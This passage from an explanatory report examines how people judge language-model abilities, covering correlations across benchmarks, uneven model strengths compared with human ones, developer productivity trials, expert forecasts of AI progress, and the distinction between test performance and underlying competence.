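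These percentages depend partly on the number of tests. By the same calculation as for the men's eight tests, 90 percent on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.88. The men's average correlation of 0.28 would give 42 percent on five tests, instead of 37 percent on eight. The number of tests therefore doesn't explain the difference between models and people in these data.

### Later models are better at everything

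Most of these collections mix old models with new ones, and new models are better at nearly everything. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and the newer model scores higher on every test with results for both, from robotics to reading charts. Across many such generations, any two benchmarks will correlate, whatever they measure. Similarly, in a sample of children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary would correlate with running speed because older children have larger vocabularies and run faster, even if the two were unrelated within any one school class.

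The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that release date accounts for a share a of the differences in scores on one benchmark and a share b on another. Then the correlation between the two benchmarks is

√(a × b) + √((1 − a) × (1 − b)) × r

where r is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each score what a straight-line trend would predict for the model's release date. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 percent of the variance on the word problems and 72 percent on the science questions, with a remaining correlation of 0.47. The first term comes to 0.58 and the second to 0.18, for a total of 0.76. About three-quarters of the correlation between these two benchmarks therefore comes from the calendar.

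These two had the weakest remaining correlation of any pair. When Krakauer removed the time trend from all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, and every correlation stayed positive. The time trend therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor.

Size probably explains part of what remains. Developers release small models alongside large ones, and the large ones tend to do better on all kinds of tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that developers know the benchmarks and work to improve on them. Human intelligence testing has no close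 equivalent to this, at least not a deliberate one.

Whether any of this counts as a distortion depends on the comparison a user has in mind. Someone choosing between a small model from 2024 and a leading one from 2026 can safely assume that the newer one is better at almost anything, and age and size are perfectly good reasons for it. Someone choosing between close rivals gets far less help. Anthropic's table includes ten tests taken by both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Opus leads on seven and Astra on three. If you drew two of the ten tests at random, they would name the same winner only 53 percent of the time. (Anthropic chose the tests, and some of the margins are tiny, but a user comparing rivals usually has to work with just this sort of evidence.)

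### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the factor peaked and then declined as developers began to specialise. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out the science questions.

| Released | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
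| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The apparent collapse in the last row rests on only four models. With so few, even completely unrelated benchmarks would correlate by chance, and the first component would still account for around 60 percent on average. A share of 64 percent is therefore compatible with almost anything, including no general factor. Krakauer acknowledges that the usual significance test can't be applied to this group.

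A decline could also result from scores bunching near the top of the tests. By late 2024 the best models were getting most of the grade-school problems and MMLU questions right. The remaining differences between such high scores are largely noise, so correlations would fall even if the models' abilities were as closely related as before. The drop from the second group to the third is better supported, since it also appears when the science questions are included (92 to 77 percent), but with seven models in each group it is still only suggestive.

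### What is left after the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a search for a second dimension in a larger set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. The second was barely larger than random numbers would produce. Its weights were high for agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long series of steps, and low for video understanding and the hardest mathematics.

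This combination puzzled the analyst at Epoch until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. So the component may reflect what one company chose to work on more than any natural division between abilities.

Epoch uses this to distinguish two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Psychologists have similarly argued for over a century about whether g causes the correlations among people's test scores or merely summarizes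 them.

For someone judging a chatbot, the difference between the two explanations matters most on unusual tasks. If the deep explanation is right, a model that has mastered law, medicine and programming will probably cope with a task it wasn't trained on. If the contingent explanation is right, it might fail completely, because its successes show only what developers have focused on. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation and suggests that a better test would be whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

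Krakauer goes further and argues that models trade abilities off against one another, but the average correlation he reports is not evidence of this. After he removed the first component from his five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, and five quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not abilities trade off. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did word problems and programming (0.53), so there may be at least two clusters of ability underneath the general one.

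### Correlated scores and unhuman profiles

These correlations show how models compare with each other, not how a model's strengths and weaknesses compare with a person's, because a correlation measures each score against the average of its own group. If every model were very bad at a task that people find trivial, the correlations between models would not change.

An invented example shows how much the two questions differ. Three people and three models take one test of knowledge and one of abstract puzzles.

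| Test-taker | Knowledge | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 30 | 80 |
| Person 2 | 50 | 85 |
| Person 3 | 70 | 90 |
| Model 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 60 |

Among the people, knowledge and puzzles correlate perfectly. They do among the models too. Someone who has seen both scores for the first two models, and then learns that the third scored 90 on knowledge, can correctly predict 60 on puzzles. But someone whose experience is entirely of people will look at Model 2's 70 on knowledge, remember that a person with that score got 90 on puzzles, and be wrong by 50 points. (Across all six test-takers together the correlation is −0.12, so a general factor that holds perfectly within each group disappears when the groups are mixed.)

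The best straight-line prediction from one task to another is

predicted score on B = average on B + r × spread of B × (distance above average on A, in standard deviations)

A judge can have the right idea of r, the correlation, and still badly mispredict a model's score on task B by using the human average for that task. Kelly and colleagues' participants may have made this mistake. They were right to suppose that an AI that beats other AIs at one subject probably beats them at another, but they had no basis for supposing that it would get about the same number of questions right in each.

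In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) count a model as jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one, since people's abilities are uneven too. For each task, they measure the model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations, capped at a limit such as 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those distances across tasks. A model that was two standard deviations above the human average on every task would score 0, meaning perfectly smooth.

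### Models and people on common scales

An analysis from September 2026 compared people and models across many benchmarks. It started from Epoch's index, which gives each model one score for general capability, and added nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The people and models could not all be placed on a single scale, because no one ranking of the tests by difficulty fits both. Most people do nearly perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse.

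The analysts therefore gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a set of weights for how much it draws on each ability:

expected score = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × S(sum of weight × ability − difficulty)

S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the guessing rate is 0.25 for a test with four options. This model is related to the Rasch model but uses several abilities instead of one. It predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did.

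They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the leading models were above every human group. The best score on the hardest set of graduate science questions was 95 percent, compared with 81 percent for people with doctorates in the relevant field and 22 percent for highly skilled people from other fields.
- On abstract puzzles, which the analysts called fluid intelligence, the leading models were probably above average adults and about level with skilled generalists, but below the other groups.
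- On agentic work, they were just reaching the level of skilled generalists.
- On older question-answering tests people came out ahead, but only because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

The first result may overstate the models' abilities. By this measure, every model released since 2023 scored above the human groups, including models that nobody would have trusted to do science. The analysts concluded that such benchmarks mostly reward recall across a whole field, whereas a specialist knows only part of it.

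The evidence that models trail experts at abstract puzzles is weaker than it looks. The table of models and human groups against benchmarks was only 6 percent full, with about six scores per test-taker, and without further assumptions the calculation gave a different set of abilities each time the analysts ran it. They added two assumptions to get a stable answer. The first was that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. The second was that experts are at least as good as generalists, and committees at least as good as their members, on every ability. The experts in the data had not taken the puzzles, so their lead over models there comes largely from this second assumption.

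Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs fit the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the leading models were still below average adults on puzzles and were about to pass every human group on agentic work. The results for scientific knowledge hardly changed. The safest reading is that models are much further ahead of people in knowledge than on puzzles, and that nobody can yet say exactly which people they have overtaken on puzzles.

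Uncertain human scores are part of the trouble. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, the September analysis put the average person at 77 percent. Morris and colleagues used 64 percent, possibly from a different selection of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 percent, which is below the first figure but above the second.

Haznitrama and colleagues avoided this problem by giving ten models and a small group of people the same tests. In one, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for reopening a box already found empty. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked, and with a record of their moves they scored about 0.98 out of 1. The models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures because they failed to work out from it what to do next. Adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score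 from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained no new information.

The team also checked whether each model did worse on the same versions of the tests as people did. Two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched people about as closely as people matched one another. The other eight either showed no relation to people's results or did relatively better on the versions where people did worse. None of the ten would stand out in a table of correlations between models.

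### Theorems and freelance projects

The systems of autumn 2026 have the strangest mix of abilities yet. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and put its results into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

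A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would be among the greatest mathematicians alive, and most people would expect them to manage ordinary office work easily. Many readers drew the same conclusion about AI. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some wondered whether an AI's proof of the hypothesis was the beginning of superintelligence. Williams takes that possibility seriously but also considers that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

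The best evidence about ordinary work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 freelance projects that professionals had completed, mostly through the site Upwork. The projects include game development, architecture, product design, data analysis and video production. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's written brief and files, and has to produce the finished work. Trained evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time.

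In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic reports that by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on this test, passed on 41.3 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The best public model therefore still failed most of the projects in the same month that a mathematician working with Claude settled the most famous open problem in mathematics.

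This contrast is easy to exaggerate. The proof and the freelance scores come from different set-ups, one of which included Alpöge. More importantly, the human score on the Remote Labor Index is 100 percent by construction, because each project is judged against a specialist's successful work. Hardly any individual could design a building, animate a film and program a game to a professional standard, and Alpöge would presumably fail most of the projects too. Fable 5.2's abilities are very broad compared with any one person's.

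The model's abilities are uneven compared with those of human specialists. It outperforms nearly all specialists in some fields but falls short of an ordinary competent one in others, and how difficult people find the work does little to predict which. Product designers, for example, would not consider a $200 job especially difficult. METR's expectation that time horizons differ enormously between kinds of work also suggests that the model's abilities are uneven.

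### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Morris and colleagues give a worked example in which it is. They compared two generations of Google's Gemini with people on a mathematics competition and on ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Mathematics | Abstract puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The first two columns are distances from the human average in standard deviations, and with only two tasks the index is half the difference between them. The index fell because the newer model improved much more on puzzles than on mathematics. But the mathematics score had almost no room to rise. People who sat the competition averaged 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect paper is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher than one that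 could only answer the fifteen competition questions. An index made from such tests will fall as models improve, even if their strongest abilities are pulling further ahead of the others. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

Models are improving at the tasks they do worst. In the September analysis, if recent trends continue, the leading models reach expert level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts on agentic work by the middle of that year, though these dates shift by anything from months to years in the four runs that gave different results. Models are also improving at what they do best, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a new theorem is above human level. They are therefore losing the weaknesses that made them look foolish beside people, but their strengths are not becoming much more like people's.

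This changes which mistakes people will make when judging a model. When the best agents could do 2.5 percent of freelance projects, the serious mistake was to assume that a model good at exams could do a professional's job. A user who concluded in October 2025 that agents couldn't do such work, and has not checked since, would now be wrong about roughly two projects in five.

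## Do experts judge language models better than laypeople?

Experts ought to be less likely than other people to hold an outdated view of what AI can do. Three kinds of people could count as experts on language models. AI researchers know how developers train and test them. Specialists, such as programmers or biologists, can tell good work in their own field from bad. Heavy users have seen far more model output than most people. Any of these advantages might help, but finding out requires comparing experts' judgments with what actually happened.

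### The developer trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison of this kind, a randomised trial at METR reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

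Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

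The trial measured the effect of AI as

change in working time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The raw figure was 34 percent, but the jobs done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Adjusting for that difference lowered the figure to 19 percent.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting | −39% |
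| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The developers, before starting | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it took about 80.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95 percent confidence interval is 2 to 39 percent). But even a 2 percent slowdown would mean the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect. METR (2025) therefore considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much safer lesson than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not be true in general.

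The developers' forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.59 for jobs without AI and 0.64 for jobs with it, so they had a fair idea of which jobs would take longest. But they misjudged the difference AI would make.

Developers can't easily learn from experience how much AI changes the time a task takes, because they don't do the same task both with and without it. Screen recordings from the trial showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken less effort for less time, but the trial did not test this.

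Becker and colleagues found some evidence for several causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, where a model can help least. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might well have saved time with the same tools.

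The machine learning experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers' and no better than the economists', although the experts knew the design of the trial and could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast. They had some reason for optimism, because two earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 21 and 56 percent, but those tasks were artificial and needed little background knowledge. No laypeople made forecasts, so the trial can't show whether the public would have done worse.

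### What newer tools changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole job while the programmer does something else. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 percent for the returning developers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for the new ones (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

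METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain never entered the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

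The slowdown of early 2025 probably no longer describes experienced developers, but this trial can't show how much time they now save or whether they still overestimate the benefit. The benefit may vary a good deal between tasks and developers. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speed-ups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the context, although some of its assumptions deliberately favour high figures.

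Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean faster delivery either. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report from October about a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. A programmer who watches an agent write a thousand lines in a few minutes sees the time saved immediately, but a colleague may be the one delayed by reviewing them.

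### Does heavy use help?

In the original trial, developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This is weak evidence, since only seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before. But it is consistent with a study by He and colleagues in which people predicted GPT-4o's economic choices, and regular users of AI were no more accurate than the rest.

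Heavy use of language models clearly helps people recognise machine-written articles, and experienced users can be excellent at it. The turns of phrase are visible in every article, so people can learn them from exposure alone. But users never see how much time a tool has saved, because that depends on how long the work would have taken without it.

In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Their estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. They put that change at 1.3 times for March 2025, during the period when the developers in the trial were losing time but believed they were saving it. The survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to treat the reported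 gains with caution.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they had the trial's result in mind. If so, knowing about the mistake may change people's estimates more than practice with the tools does, though it would take another trial to show that the lower estimates are more accurate.

### Specialists on their own fields

Specialists can check a model's work more easily than anyone else, but predicting what the next model will do is a different skill. Professional forecasting is a useful test case because the results are public. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

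Cowen looks much closer to being right. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a large public tournament. De Neufville, who forecasts professionally and has worked with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. That was probably true then, but he had also suspected that language models might be poorly suited to forecasting. He dropped that doubt partly because models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. This is the familiar inference from one ability to another, and the tournament results are better evidence of forecasting ability.

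Some mathematicians were also surprised by the large set of proofs that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected responses from the field. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two otherwise unrelated problems. These were written after the release, and people with something striking to say were probably more likely to write in, so the responses don't establish what mathematicians in general had expected.

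Expectations are also hard to recover later unless people wrote down their forecasts in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. He complains that people now say nobody doubted it could happen, and name a new feat that would really impress them.

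### Forecasts of mathematics

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares that estimate with the actual date, September 2026, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. In November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) added the Riemann hypothesis to the year's results.

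Hobbyist forecasters were about 15 years closer than people who built AI systems for a living. Metaculus' *AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025*, a page on a forecasting site that anyone can join, shows a November 2024 prediction of October 2039. Its question was also stricter, since the AI had to work independently and its proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Answers to such surveys can depend heavily on the wording, but the gap is hard to explain by wording alone because the stricter question got the earlier date.

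*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert forecast gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. The panel's members of the public and its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting world events, gave similar answers.

A forecast of 10 percent isn't refuted when the event happens, because such events should happen one time in ten. Forecasters usually score each prediction with

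Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Ten percent on an event that happened scores 0.81, and even odds would have scored 0.25. Someone whose 10 percent forecasts are well calibrated will get nine scores of 0.01 for every 0.81, an average of 0.09. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether people are too cautious.

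### A longer record, with errors both ways

Todd's own forecasts fit this pattern. He was more optimistic than most, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. Even so, he gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with checkable answers, would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026.

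One of his explanations is that he misread how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so equal gains in ability change the score a little near the bottom and a lot in the middle. The log-odds of success are a better measure of progress than the raw score. A rise from 2 to 4 percent adds 0.71 to the log-odds, close to the 0.81 added by a rise from 10 to 20 percent, while a rise from 10 to 12 percent adds only 0.20. Someone who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects another two points next year will usually guess far too low.

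Todd concludes that the public and superforecasters underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is the most direct comparison of experts with laypeople, and the experts did modestly better. However, errors on related questions aren't independent evidence. If progress in general speeds up, a forecaster who assumed the old rate will predict too little progress on every benchmark.

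Forecasters who followed AI closely predicted benchmark results a year ahead quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 people who answered a survey of mostly technical questions. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
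|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents expected too much of models at fixing bugs and too little at cybersecurity, and they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Those who expected AI to outdo people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI also cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated how much models could help people with biological work, so knowing biology evidently wasn't enough to judge this.

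Other predictions have badly overestimated AI. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 12 prominent predictions it follows. Four were wrong: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than typical ones.

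In an earlier survey, AI researchers gave dates by which they thought various milestones had a 50% chance of being reached. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored these forecasts and found that six milestones arrived later than predicted and six earlier, which is the even split that good forecasts of this kind should produce. The researchers' large error about mathematics therefore doesn't show that they are always too cautious.

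### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project is the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, at different times gave artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving. They now define the term roughly as AI that beats top experts at virtually every task.

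| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |

Both moved their forecast dates later during 2025. But in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts for the automation of programming more than a year earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, they had changed their forecasts little and felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

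Less than three months later, they changed their minds again. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). Even their most aggressive August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

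All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of such a system arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Ten months earlier, Lifland's median estimate for that was 2035.

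Later in November, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had already revised his views in much the same way. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than the old trend, without the large jumps that had seemed possible. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent.

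Good forecasts should move in both directions as news arrives, as Kokotajlo's did between 2022 and 2026, so frequent changes alone don't show poor judgment. The size of the November change is more troubling because it rests largely on a single estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The new dates are untested, and the forecasters may be as wrong about 2027 as they were about 2026.

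### Performance and competence

Researchers also disagree about what a test result means. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says on some occasion. The distinction applies to other abilities too. Tests measure performance, and researchers have to infer competence from it. A tired accountant may add up a column wrongly despite knowing how to add, and a pupil can copy the right answer without knowing how to add.

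In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that people infer too much when they treat scores on abstract puzzles as a measure of "intelligence". Doing so assumes that a single inner property explains success on many tasks, which they think nobody has shown. They note that the models that do best on such puzzles aren't always the ones that people prefer or that do best at practical tasks. This evidence is weak because it rests on a few comparisons, and scores correlate strongly across wider collections of benchmarks.

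They would rather measure how widely and reliably a model succeeds. Two models with the same average can be very different, since one may fail only the hardest tasks and the other may fail some trivial ones. Their measure, simplified here to a list of tasks, is

spread² = Σ success rate × (difficulty − average difficulty of successes)²

generality = 1 / spread

On ten tasks with difficulties from 1 to 10, a model that passes the five easiest and fails the rest has a spread of 3.2 and a generality of 0.32. A model that passes each task half the time has the same average score, but a spread of 6.4 and a generality of 0.16. Generality needs to be read alongside the average score, because a model that passes only the easiest task would have a spread of zero and infinite generality.

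It is harder to decide whether the formula should use difficulty for humans or for the model. If it uses human difficulty, a model that follows its own perfectly regular order of difficulty will look erratic. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources a task requires, but the same task may require many resources from one system and few from another.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers who guard against seeing models as too humanlike can make the opposite mistake, in two ways. They may blame a failure on missing competence when something incidental to the ability interfered, such as confusing instructions or too little room to write out the working. They may also dismiss a success because the model reached it in a way that people don't.

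Experts can make both kinds of error. Lin argues that researchers hold folk theories of language models alongside their technical knowledge, and that a slogan such as "stochastic parrots" becomes a folk theory when people repeat it without the argument it originally summarised. Lin found such a theory in the guidance of the Association for Psychological Science. As of April 2026, its policy described models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", without naming a task that could test the claim.

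### A fairer test and a shallow success

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed that an unequal test can hide a language model's ability. Earlier work had found that models were worse than people at sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", where each verb has to agree with the right noun. But the people had received instructions and a good deal of training on the task, while the models had received neither. Lampinen gave the large model Chinchilla a short prompt with a few example sentences, which was still much less help than the people had received. Chinchilla then did better than the people, even on more deeply nested sentences.

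The examples may have taught the model something it didn't know, but the same could be true of the people. Lampinen's reanalysis suggested that they may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and few researchers would now doubt that leading models can handle grammar of this kind. Incidental obstacles still affect newer models. GPT-5, for instance, looked much worse at planning in the hidden-token game until Haznitrama and colleagues added a written description of the picture.

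A small network trained by Neel Nanda and colleagues learned to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a limit, by a method people don't use. It turned each number into an angle and added the numbers by combining rotations, using trigonometry. It gave right answers to sums it had never seen, so it would be odd to say that it couldn't add.

Other successes really are shallow, as the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 could solve stories that psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and someone who can't see inside reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that this person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that they would expect chocolate. A person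 who understood the first story would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

Ullman argued that a few failures of this kind should count for more than a high average score. Millière and Rathkopf's argument implies that a failure needs as much scrutiny as a success. The two positions can be reconciled because each supports a different change to a test. If removing an incidental obstacle restores a model's performance, the competence was probably there. If the model gives the same answer after a change that should have altered it, the model was probably relying on a shortcut. The network that did clock arithmetic passes this second check and GPT-3.5 fails it, although neither worked as a person would. Researchers should give people the altered tasks too, since small changes also cause people to make mistakes.

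Ullman tested GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, so his result is not evidence about today's models. Kosinski later used stricter tests, in which a model had to solve each false-belief story along with matched versions where the belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of these tests. A right answer about the transparent bag would prove little now, because newer models may well have been trained on the published story. The 2026 tests are more informative. They measure whether models can apply what they recognise about a character's mind, and the results vary widely between models and benchmarks.

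## When does misjudged ability become misplaced trust, and what reduces it?

Misjudging a model does harm mainly when it changes what someone does. A patient who overrates a chatbot but still calls a doctor loses nothing, while one who expects little of it but follows its advice because no doctor is available may be harmed. Researchers therefore distinguish trust, which people report in surveys, from reliance, which is acting on a model's output.

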